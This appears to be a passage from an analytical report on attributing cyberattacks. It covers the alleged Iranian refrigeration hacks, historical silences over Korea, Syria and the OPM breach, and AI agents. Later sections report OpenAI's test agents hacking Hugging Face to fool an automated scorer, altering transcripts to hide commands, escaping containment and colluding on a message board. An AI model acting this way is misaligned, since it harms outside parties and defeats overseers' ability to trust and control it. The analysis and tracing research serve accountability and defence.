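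The EU responded carefully on 10 November, when its spokesman offered "full solidarity" and said that it took note of France's attribution, according to Europa Press' *La UE trabaja en nuevas sanciones contra Irán*. Six days later its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said more bluntly that the attacks showed European countries were within Tehran's reach. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, told Iran that hybrid acts would not divide the allies, according to a dpa report carried by 24 Chasa's *Германия предупреди Иран* (2026). Belgium had no evidence linking the attacks on its own shops to Iran, to any other attacker or to the attack in France, TRT Haber's *AB, Fransa’nın İran’ı sorumlu tuttuğu siber saldırılara karşı ortak yanıt vermeye hazır* reported.

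The American position is known mostly from second-hand reports. A New York Times reporter, citing three sources, wrote on X that US intelligence agencies had "low confidence" in their assessment that Iran was responsible and had not settled on a particular group. "Low confidence" describes the strength of the evidence, so Washington and Paris may still agree about who probably did it. Rubio said the French accusation "doesn't surprise us" but would not say whether the United States had helped. Reuters reported that Microsoft had privately linked Iran to the attack at least two weeks before France did.

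Two Russian-aligned hacking groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, complicated attribution of the second wave by claiming responsibility for attacks on refrigeration systems across Europe. Researchers doubted the claims because the groups' previous attacks had been much smaller and the press had already begun to speculate when they came forward. The Kremlin called the suspicion of Russian involvement absurd. A false claim takes a hacking group almost no effort, and it gives any government reluctant to accuse Iran a second suspect to investigate. By November, anyone could also have copied the French attack. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, said the similar method used against the blood service did not prove that the attacker was the same.

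### What sanctions followed

France summoned Iran's ambassador, and Paris prosecutors requested international arrest warrants for the unit's leader and two deputies. The foreign ministry reserved the right to take "public and non-public" countermeasures, according to The Tribune's *Unable to manage fridges*, so France may also have responded in secret.

By 17 November the EU was still preparing sanctions. According to UA.News' *France seeks EU sanctions against Iran over alleged cyberattacks*, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that a "very large majority" of members supported them and expected agreement before a mid-December meeting. However, all 27 members have to agree. Kallas did not give a date or say whom the sanctions would target.

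The EU has been slow in such cases even when there was time to gather evidence. On 16 March 2026 its members agreed sanctions on Emennet Pasargad, an Iranian company, for attacks on Charlie Hebdo in 2023 and the Paris Olympics in 2024, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *The EU sanctions several private cyber offensive ecosystem actors* (2026). That was 38 months after the first attack and about 20 months after the second.

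New sanctions may not change much either, since earlier measures did not prevent the October attack. The EU had put the whole Revolutionary Guards on its terrorist list in February 2026. Two of the three men France named had been under American sanctions since February 2024, and the United States had offered up to $10 million for information about them, according to The National's *Inside Iran's cyber-hacking operations* (2026).

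### Doubt or unwillingness to escalate

Governments that don't want a confrontation have a reason to emphasise doubt, so their explanations for holding back are unreliable. A better test is whether they did more once the doubt had gone.

In Crimea they did not do much more. The EU did not impose broad economic sanctions until more than three months after Putin's admission, and by then MH17 had been shot down. The United States supported Albania's attribution, but Albania still did not ask its allies to invoke Article 5. Nine days after the drones entered Poland, Estonia reported that three Russian fighter jets had spent 12 minutes in its airspace. Russia denied it, but a piloted jet is much harder to explain as a stray than a jammed drone. The allies again consulted, issued a warning and did not retaliate. Doubt about the drones' purpose therefore probably made little difference to NATO's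 response.

In three of the five cases, unwillingness to escalate explains the limited response better than doubt about who was responsible. The exception is Nord Stream, where governments did not know whom to blame at first, although they later had other reasons to do little. It is too early to judge the refrigeration attacks, but if the EU adopts sanctions while American agencies still have low confidence in the attribution, doubt will not have been the main obstacle. Five well-known cases are not a representative sample, and they leave out attacks that the victims kept quiet about.

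Unwillingness to escalate can be reasonable, since no ally would have been safer if NATO had gone to war over spoiled food or a damaged roof. But an attacker can repeat small operations, each too minor to justify a serious response. NATO's 2021 declaration about a series of cyberattacks was meant to address this problem, but the allies can add attacks together only if they agree that the same party carried them out. The French, Belgian and German investigators had not agreed on that as of November 2026.

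### Whether joint statements help

Governments increasingly name attackers together. The United States has publicly blamed other states for cyberattacks since 2014, Britain since 2017, and Germany and the Netherlands since 2018, according to Le Rubicon's *Dénoncer publiquement la Russie* (2025). In 2019, France made its first direct public attributions, for threats that its partners had already linked to Russia and North Korea, but in the refrigeration case it made the attribution before its partners did.

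NATO's statements often repeat a member's accusation without adopting it. In the *Statement of solidarity by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), the allies "recognise" that the Czech Republic had blamed China for hacking its foreign ministry. The *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) condemns Russia directly, but uses the same verb for the findings of Estonia, France, Britain and the United States about the GRU. This wording makes consensus easier because an ally can sign without having judged the evidence. The 32 signatures therefore don't show that 32 countries independently confirmed an accusation. Many may rest on one country's intelligence, like the reasons McNamara gave for believing in the second Tonkin attack.

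The most coordinated effort came on 13 July 2026. The EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) described a network of Russian agencies and proxies and announced the EU's largest package of cyber sanctions. NATO condemned Russia the same day, and France published its own accusation against a unit of the FSB. All 27 EU members had agreed to the sanctions, so a joint response is possible even when it requires unanimity, but it can take a long time. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) dates the unit's attacks on military email accounts from 2017.

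There is little evidence that such statements deter anyone. NATO condemned Russian sabotage and cyber interference in May 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies deeply concerned about recent Russian hybrid operations on allied territory* (2024), and condemned Russian cyber activity in July 2025. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) called that activity "persistent". But Russia might have attacked even more without the statements, and governments may have become better at detecting attacks. A fairer test would compare how the activity of hacking groups changed after governments named them with how the activity of similar, unnamed groups changed over the same period.

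Le Rubicon notes that some governments also use attribution statements to warn the public and make it more resilient to foreign interference. The French report listed the brands of industrial equipment and the network port that Shahid Kaveh had been scanning, so the equipment's owners could act without deciding whether France was right about Iran.

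## When states choose not to name the attacker

France blamed Iran four weeks after hackers spoiled food in French shops. Freezers had failed in a similar way at six American military bases in August, yet by 10 November the Pentagon had not said who was responsible, or even that the freezers had been hacked. A silent government may still be looking for the culprit, or it may know or strongly suspect who did it and have decided not to say, which is tacit non-attribution. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, so anyone who claims that a silence is deliberate needs evidence that the government knew and chose not to say.

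### Reasons to keep quiet

*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) sets out what a government should consider before it names a hacker. The government first has to know its goal, which might be to establish a rule of conduct, deter further attacks, force the attacker to rebuild its tools, warn other targets, bring allies together or raise the standing of its own agencies. How easy it is to name the attacker then depends on the intelligence the government holds, the severity of the incident, the government's relations with the attacker and what it can do afterwards. The government can also complain to the attacker in private.

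States often stay silent mainly to protect intelligence, because an attacker that learns it is being watched may evade further surveillance. Most states also spy, so a government that condemns an act of espionage may be condemning what its own agencies do. A public accusation can also damage relations with the attacker. It may harden hostility and make it difficult for either government to back down, whereas silence lets the attacker stop without losing face.

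Some governments stay silent only until they are ready to name the attacker. On 13 April 2018, Dutch officers caught four members of Russia's GRU in a car full of hacking equipment beside the headquarters of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. The Netherlands expelled them but did not announce this until 4 October. It had almost no secret sources to protect, since it had the men's passports and a receipt for a taxi from the GRU barracks to the airport. Egloff and Smeets note that the Dutch government spent part of those six months working with Britain and the United States to persuade other governments to speak up. Within a day of the announcement, 17 other states and two international organisations had supported it.

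### Soviet pilots over Korea

The political scientist Austin Carson studies cases in which a government keeps its enemy's secret. From late 1950 until spring 1953, Soviet airmen and anti-aircraft crews took part in every major air battle of the Korean War. John Schuessler, reviewing Carson's book *Secret Wars* in Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), puts their number at 40,000 to 70,000. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the pilots wore Chinese uniforms. According to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*, Stalin feared American bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack.

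Washington soon found out that Soviet pilots were flying in the Korean War. By the end of March 1951, American listeners had intercepted pilots and ground controllers speaking excellent Russian. American pilots were also hearing Russian voices from enemy cockpits every day, according to the Washington Times (2003). In late 1951 and early 1952, intelligence agencies described a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union, according to Winter-Levy's *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (2019). But General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, publicly attributed the enemy's strength to China, which he called "one of the major air powers of the world".

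According to Korean War Educator, Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff at the time, later explained that if officials had disclosed the facts, "the American public would demand retaliation". His account is a recollection, but it fits what the agencies knew when Vandenberg spoke. Officials may also have wanted to keep their interception of Soviet radio traffic secret. That motive seems weaker, because anyone with a fighter's radio could hear the Russians, and Moscow must have realised this.

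Carson argues in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) and the later book that states stay silent mainly to keep a limited war limited. Leaders fear that angry citizens will force them to retaliate and that the enemy will misread their intentions, and silence reduces both risks. Carson borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of a "backstage", where rivals can break the limits of a war out of the public's sight while appearing to respect them. They need no agreement to do this, because each takes the other's silence as a sign of restraint. Carson calls this "tacit collusion".

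Carson tested the theory on 16 interventions in four wars, and Schuessler reports that it was right about both the outcome and the reasoning in 12. He still sees a tension in the theory, because if a large war would be a disaster for everyone, it is unclear why citizens who want to escalate would have so much influence. He suspects that rivals collude in wars they could accept losing, and would not expect them to in an American war with China over Taiwan. Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, points out that a democratic leader who hides a foreign intervention may look weak, and may be in worse trouble if the truth comes out.

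It is also uncertain what Stalin knew in the Korean case. Winter-Levy writes that the Soviets had good reason to expect the Americans to detect their pilots, but according to Air and Space Forces Magazine, Stalin probably believed he could keep them secret. If he did not realise that Washington knew, its silence could not have reassured him. It could still have spared President Truman a public demand for retaliation, so Carson's theory fits this case better on domestic pressure than on signals between rivals.

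The silence also did little harm to the United States in the air, where its forces were already fighting the Soviet pilots. One American listener recalled in American Heritage that the listeners came to know the Soviet controllers' voices and could work out where they were sending their fighters. Washington did give up the chance to accuse Moscow and rally its allies against it. Nitze's fear that an accusation would start a third world war was reasonable, though nobody can show that it would have.

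### The reactor in the Syrian desert

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria. Israel, the United States and Syria all knew it was an unfinished nuclear reactor, and Israel had shown American officials photographs of its interior that spring. Israel's military censor stopped the local press from reporting the raid, and Washington declined to comment. Syria said that its air defences had driven off Israeli jets and that the jets had dropped their bombs on empty land.

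Syria therefore named the intruder but hid the damage. In the "blame game" model described earlier, weakness explains this, but Syria also had a reactor to hide that it had not declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. It cleared away the ruins within weeks.

The American and Israeli silence is easier to explain because officials later gave their reasons. When the United States published its evidence in April 2008, President George W. Bush said he had worried that early disclosure would increase the risk of confrontation or retaliation. Israel did not formally admit the raid until March 2018, when officials who had planned it said they had wanted to leave President Assad room to deny that anything important had happened. As they had hoped, Syria never retaliated, though it might have held back anyway because its armed forces were much weaker.

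The secrecy helped to avoid a war, but it also allowed other explanations to spread, including reports that Israel had bombed weapons on their way to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia. It also hampered the IAEA, whose director, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that nobody had given him the evidence in time. Syria had months to remove the proof, and it had cleared the site long before inspectors arrived in June 2008. The agency took until May 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

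### The stolen personnel files

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen government staff records. The number of people affected eventually reached about 22 million. Many of the files came from applicants for security clearances, who must describe their debts, relatives and foreign contacts. Unnamed officials blamed China almost at once. Later that month James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" and said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", but the White House made no formal accusation.

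Officials told the Washington Post in July that the administration had decided not to blame China publicly, partly because doing so might reveal American capabilities. In September Clapper gave senators another reason. He regarded the theft as espionage, which the United States also practises, and said that people in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks. These accounts are better evidence than Nitze's recollection because officials gave them while the decision was still in force.

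The same administration had indicted five Chinese officers in 2014 for stealing from American companies. It wanted China to accept a rule against commercial theft, and in September 2015 President Xi Jinping agreed to one. Accusing China over the personnel files would have confused the case for that rule, since Washington was not offering to stop stealing other governments' secrets. Egloff and Smeets make a similar point about the Dutch case, that accusing another state of spying is a poor way to set rules.

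Clapper's remarks made clear whom the United States suspected, but the administration withheld the formal charge and the evidence, and China took advantage. In December 2015 its state news agency reported that an investigation had found the breach to be a criminal case, not a state-sponsored attack. Washington had published no findings to counter that claim. John Bolton, then national security adviser, openly blamed China in September 2018, more than three years after the theft became public and too late to affect the response.

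### Spoiled food at six military stores

On 26 August 2026, Fort Huachuca in Arizona posted on Facebook that a freezer at its commissary, the base's food shop, had gone into defrost mode and heated all the food. Five other bases had similar trouble. Freezers defrost routinely, as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Suspects Cyberattack After Freezers at Six US Military Bases* points out, so the defrosting alone did not prove a hack.

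The first report of a suspected hack came two months later, in Satter, Vicens and Stewart's *Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say* (2026). Within a day, DiMolfetta's *Officials suspect Iran in series of cyberattacks on military base freezers* (2026) named Iran as a suspect. His two sources warned that the assessment could change, according to Interia GeekWeek's *Iran podejrzewany o nietypowy cyberatak. Chodzi o lodówki w amerykańskich bazach* (2026). On 9 November a source told Reuters that the Pentagon considered Iran a suspect but was still investigating. Reuters could not establish whether there were other suspects or whether the freezer failures were connected to the French attacks, according to The Straits Times' *French officials suspect Iran is behind refrigerator hacks, sources say*.

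The Pentagon has said very little. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Trust us when we say it was 'spoiled'* (2026), it acknowledged "speculation regarding a potential cyber incident" and declined to comment on a continuing criminal investigation. On 10 November, KJZZ reported that the Pentagon had still not officially concluded that the failures were a cyberattack.

This does not yet amount to tacit non-attribution. In the three older cases, officials explained their silence, or documents showed that they knew more than they said. Here the suspicion comes from unnamed sources, and an ordinary criminal inquiry is enough to explain why nobody will discuss it. Eleven weeks is also short compared with the almost six months the Netherlands waited after catching its culprits in the act. Fear of starting a war explains less here than it did in Korea, because the United States and Iran had been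 at war since February. The Pentagon might have other reasons for silence, such as protecting its sources or not wanting to publicize that an enemy can reach equipment on American bases. Those reasons would become more plausible if the inquiry ended and the Pentagon published no finding.

In KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026), Omri Segev Moyal, whose Israeli company investigated an attack on a food plant's freezers in May, described the American, European and Israeli incidents as one campaign. He is confident that Iranian military hackers attacked the plant. That does not show who attacked the commissaries, but his explanation is fuller than any the Pentagon has given.

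### Whether naming changes attackers' behaviour

Declining to name an attacker seriously weakens deterrence only if naming deters, and few researchers have tested whether it does. Egloff and Smeets cite one study, by Armelli and colleagues at Columbia University in 2020, of what happened after public disclosures about nine hacking groups. It concluded that if the aim was to deter similar behaviour, the disclosures had "unequivocally failed". But the groups did pause their operations, which suggests that they had to spend time and effort responding to the exposure. Nine groups is a small sample, and a group that switched to tools nobody recognised would also have seemed to pause.

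China's commercial hacking is the most encouraging case. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply since mid-2014, soon after the indictment of the five officers. However, China was also reorganising its armed forces, and Washington later threatened sanctions, so the indictment may explain only part of the decline.

Naming the attacker can also backfire. Egloff and Smeets cite work suggesting that a determined attacker is more likely to escalate when exposed. A terrorist group might welcome the attention. Some analysts believe that publicity about Russian influence operations encouraged Iran to expand its own.

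The defensive benefits may be more reliable. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said that network administrators fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it, though this was her impression rather than a measurement. Governments can get some of the same benefit without naming anyone by publishing technical warnings. *Hackers are targeting refrigerators worldwide, US agencies warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a warning that American agencies issued on 5 November.

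Silence probably harms relations with allies more than it weakens deterrence. A government can share its suspicions privately, and the Pentagon's investigators have been in touch with the French. But allied parliaments and voters hear nothing, and the government can hardly ask the UN to condemn a state it has not accused. Egloff and Smeets also warn that if a government tolerates an act for long enough, others may conclude that it accepts the act as legitimate.

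Such secrets are also harder to keep than they were in 1951. Security companies track the same hackers that governments do, and amateur investigators such as Bellingcat have exposed Russian agents. Egloff and Smeets therefore advise governments to plan for a leak. If the secret gets out, voters learn about the attack and the concealment together, which gives those who already distrust the intelligence agencies another reason for distrust. Winter-Levy asks how to judge democratic leaders who deceive the public to avoid a wider war. Truman's officials had a strong case for deceiving the public, but they made it only to one another. Much of the truth about the Soviet pilots came out in the 1990s, during efforts to find out what had happened to missing American airmen.

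## Tracing harm done by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on computers with little human direction. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not discover that it was responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. During the Korean War, by contrast, American officials knew in 1951 who was flying the enemy's jets but kept quiet about it.

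### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent but admitted that it did not know which AI model the agent ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. In both cases, it assumed that an outside attacker had chosen the model. The company also noticed that the agent seemed to use software built for security research, which in hindsight was a good clue that this was a test.

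ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes "days of speculation", but some coverage was cautious. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), published on 20 July, repeated that the model was unknown and named no suspect. People argued more about Hugging Face's complaint that commercial models had refused to help it analyse the attack, forcing it to use a Chinese one. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, argued that safety restrictions put American models at a disadvantage. He drew this policy lesson before anyone had publicly identified the attacker.

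OpenAI learned partly by accident that its own agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's own research network, but the staff did not yet suspect a link to Hugging Face.

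The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two that its attacker had taken. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

### Whether outsiders could have found the answer

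Hugging Face had records of the break-in, and OpenAI had the agents' files and logs. The match between the two sets of evidence is convincing because the companies collected them separately.

Hugging Face had the server name, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI unaided, but it is unclear when it noticed the name or whether it knew whose server it was. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, some of which were submissions to an evaluation. An investigator with both clues could have suspected a test at OpenAI. But an intruder who had broken into OpenAI could also have attacked from its server, as Turla did with Iranian servers, and ruling that out required OpenAI's logs. If OpenAI had denied everything, outsiders could have strongly suspected it but not proved it.

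OpenAI might also have missed the connection. The alert on 19 July came from activity unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, its staff might not have looked for stolen passwords.

When the attacker is someone's malfunctioning agent, the main reason to identify the operator is that the operator can switch it off. The uncertainty did little further harm to Hugging Face, which had already removed the intruder. It did more harm at OpenAI, where testing continued and agents gained control of part of the research network on 19 July. OpenAI began shutting down the tests the next day but did not stop all training and use of the main experimental model until 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

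A company has reason to hide such an accident, which makes its confession more believable. But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that a story about a dangerously capable model is also good marketing, and advises scepticism until others corroborate it. Hugging Face's records corroborate who was responsible, but contain much less evidence about why the agents did it.

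### What independent investigators could check

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged information on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

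The investigation changed the explanation of the motive. In July OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the answers to a test of hacking skill. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The public learned who was responsible within five days but waited another five weeks for a better account of the motive.

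The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They mistakenly expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and developed a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such substitutions, all of them small. Hugging Face had separate records, so the tampering does not cast doubt on OpenAI's responsibility. It would matter more if the developer's logs were the only evidence.

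OpenAI limited what the researchers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they looked only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledged making some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but stood by their conclusions.

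There was also so much material that the researchers had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they called these agents often unreliable. The researchers' work is good evidence of what the agents under investigation did that week, but it can't settle whether OpenAI should have prevented it. METR has since called for fuller access in such cases, including staff interviews and searches of training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

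### Whether to blame the agents or the company

Once everyone agreed that the agents were OpenAI's, people argued over whether to blame the agents or the company. OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on the test and willing to go to "extreme lengths". Hendrix (2026) writes in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers saw this description as an attempt to shift the blame from OpenAI's executives and engineers to its AI.

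Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". In his view, the AI had followed its instructions, which called for complex attacks. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told the same newspaper that, as far as anyone could tell, the AI "did this hack all by itself" and had apparently chosen Hugging Face as a target on its own.

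The case against OpenAI grew stronger in August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over an internal server. It took the server offline and made repairs, then resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents.

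But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of them continued after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. According to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, however, one agent described another's activity as malicious and took no part. The instructions therefore explain why the agents were looking for weaknesses, but not why so many of them attacked a company outside the test.

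OpenAI eventually accepted both explanations in part. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Neither explanation excuses OpenAI, which was responsible for both training and containing the models.

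*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) treats cyber weapons much as the naval convention treats warships. If a military command deploys an autonomous system, the state is responsible for what the system does. Malik and colleagues find it harder to hold an individual commander criminally liable, because a fast system may do harm before the commander has any warning. OpenAI is not a state, and it did have warnings, though they were mostly about its own network rather than attacks on other companies.

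OpenAI withdrew the experimental model and promised both tighter containment and better training. It did not have to choose between the two explanations, so the dispute over blame did not delay its response. The dispute matters more for deciding who should pay for such accidents and whether companies can be trusted to investigate themselves.

### How people divide the blame

Cools and Shea-Blymyer disagreed about how much the AI had decided for itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how this affects ordinary people's judgments. They recruited British and American participants online and gave them a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how much each had caused the losses and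 how much each was to blame.

In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks banks. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking banks. In the second, the user told it to make money and left the method to the AI. In the third, the user gave neither instruction, and the AI decided to hack the banks to gain power.

| Who made the decisions | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
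|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI did the hacking every time, but people blamed it more than the user only when it had chosen the method. Choosing the goal as well made no significant difference to the AI's rating as a cause. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, and participants judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that had made the same decision. When the story included the AI's developer, people saw the developer as a major cause too, which reduced the user's share but not the AI's.

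Cools's account of the Hugging Face attack resembles the first row of the table, and Shea-Blymyer's resembles the second. The results suggest that people who accept Shea-Blymyer's account will blame the AI more, which gives a company a reason to emphasise how independently its agents acted. But participants rated each party separately, so they could blame all of them heavily. The strong blame ratings for developers suggest that blaming an AI does not necessarily clear the company behind it.

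The stories were invented, and participants knew who had done what, whereas real responders often don't. Real responders may also have loyalties, as voters do when they decide which party's officials to blame for a disaster. An experiment that described the same AI attack as the work of either an American or a Chinese company would show whether the company's nationality matters as much as the AI's autonomy.

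### When people direct the agents

When people deliberately use agents to do harm, investigators face the older problem of finding out who those people are and whom they work for. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, said it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to spy on about thirty organisations. Critics in the security industry said it had published too little evidence. Anthropic gave other defenders no technical traces to check and did not explain how it had linked the accounts to the Chinese state.

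Anthropic could see how the agent worked much better than Hugging Face could, because the operators' requests had passed through Anthropic's systems. But those requests may show only what a customer wanted done, not who employed the customer. Before its announcement, Anthropic had closed the accounts and warned victims, which was worthwhile whether or not the operators worked for China. The dispute mattered more to anyone who wanted to hold China responsible. Academics writing in 2026 still called the group "suspected".

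Google made a more limited claim on 16 November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found a system called "exploit_agent". The system compares software before and after a security update to find the flaw it fixed, then attacks sites that have not installed the update. It appears to have attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. UA.News' *Google reports likely first fully automated AI cyberattack* notes that Google called the hackers Russian-speaking because of the language in their technical documentation.

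Google named no group or state, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Its evidence included Russian comments in the code and a settings file that told users where to enter their access keys. The next day the American site Human Events published *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* (Stevenson, 2026). The headline turned a judgment about the hackers' language into a claim about their nationality and described the hackers as bots.

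The Russian outlet Pravda.ru replied that the comments prove very little. It argued that Russian speakers live in many countries, programmers copy each other's code, attackers plant false clues, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer did, and AI models can now write code and notes in dozens of languages. These objections are sound, although Pravda.ru has an interest in defending Russia and complained about a search for a "Russian trace" when Google had not blamed the Russian state.

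A note about where to enter keys looks more like help for colleagues than a clue left for investigators. Even so, it suggests only that the author expected some users to read Russian. The people who wrote the system may not have attacked the French sites. Website owners don't need to know who was responsible to protect themselves, since installing updates quickly helps against anyone who uses such a system.

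### Finding the account behind an agent

Investigators could trace some agents faster by using the records of the companies that host AI models. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, start from the problem that Hugging Face and OpenAI faced. The victim can see what an agent does but not which account runs it, while the hosting company can see the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. Their method connects the two in four steps:

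1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent is about to read.
2. It notes when the agent reads it.
3. It asks the hosting company to search its logs for the canary within that short period.
4. The company finds the matching session and the account behind it.

The simplest canary is an unusual string of text, such as the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19" in a reply from customer support. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations, so an accidental match is very unlikely. Such a string works when the operator is not trying to hide, as with a badly configured agent that floods a website with requests.

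A malicious operator could remove or rewrite odd strings before the model sees them. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in the meaning of the content, for example in a particular combination of topic and tone during a phone call, or of subject, layout and style on a web page. Removing these features also removes information the agent needs to do its job. Other content might share one of these features by chance, so the hosting company looks for sessions that contain enough of them together.

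In tests on real agents, the text strings identified the right session almost every time, and the hidden signals survived attempts to remove them. Chocron and colleagues also found that hosting companies could search their logs on a large scale. The researchers accept that ordinary investigations can already solve individual cases, but argue that agents will cause more incidents than investigators can handle one at a time.

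The method cannot trace a model that runs on the operator's own computers, which was one of Hugging Face's two guesses. It works only while the agent is still reading what investigators can plant, and only if the hosting company is honest and keeps logs. A match leads to an account, which the operator may have stolen or opened under a false name. Investigators would then face the same gap as with George's login in Lin's invented case.

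Hugging Face could have used a canary only if it had noticed the agents while they were still inside its systems. OpenAI would also have had to search its internal test logs as well as its customers' accounts, and to report a match that incriminated the company. A canary might catch only some of exploit_agent's activity because, according to Actualno, the system combines hosted models with others that run locally. In the Anthropic case, the company already knew which accounts were involved, so a canary would have added no evidence about who was behind them.

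## Whether an AI's attack could be blamed on someone else

Hugging Face did not know for five days whose agents had broken into its systems, but the uncertainty did the company little further harm. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the same kind of uncertainty could have started a war. Players had to advise the American president after a cyberattack of unknown origin killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

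### Four meetings about the same attack

RAND ran this exercise, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as cabinet-level officials in a two-hour meeting of the committee that advises the president on national security. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All the players in the fourth session were current or former officials, compared with only one in the third.

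The attack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. A fictional intelligence report described similar attacks around the world. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents that nobody controlled were responsible. The agents had spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, so nobody knew what they were trying to do.

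All four groups discussed who was most likely to be responsible before they learned the answer. The response they wanted and the role they wanted China to play depended on who the culprit was.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
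| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

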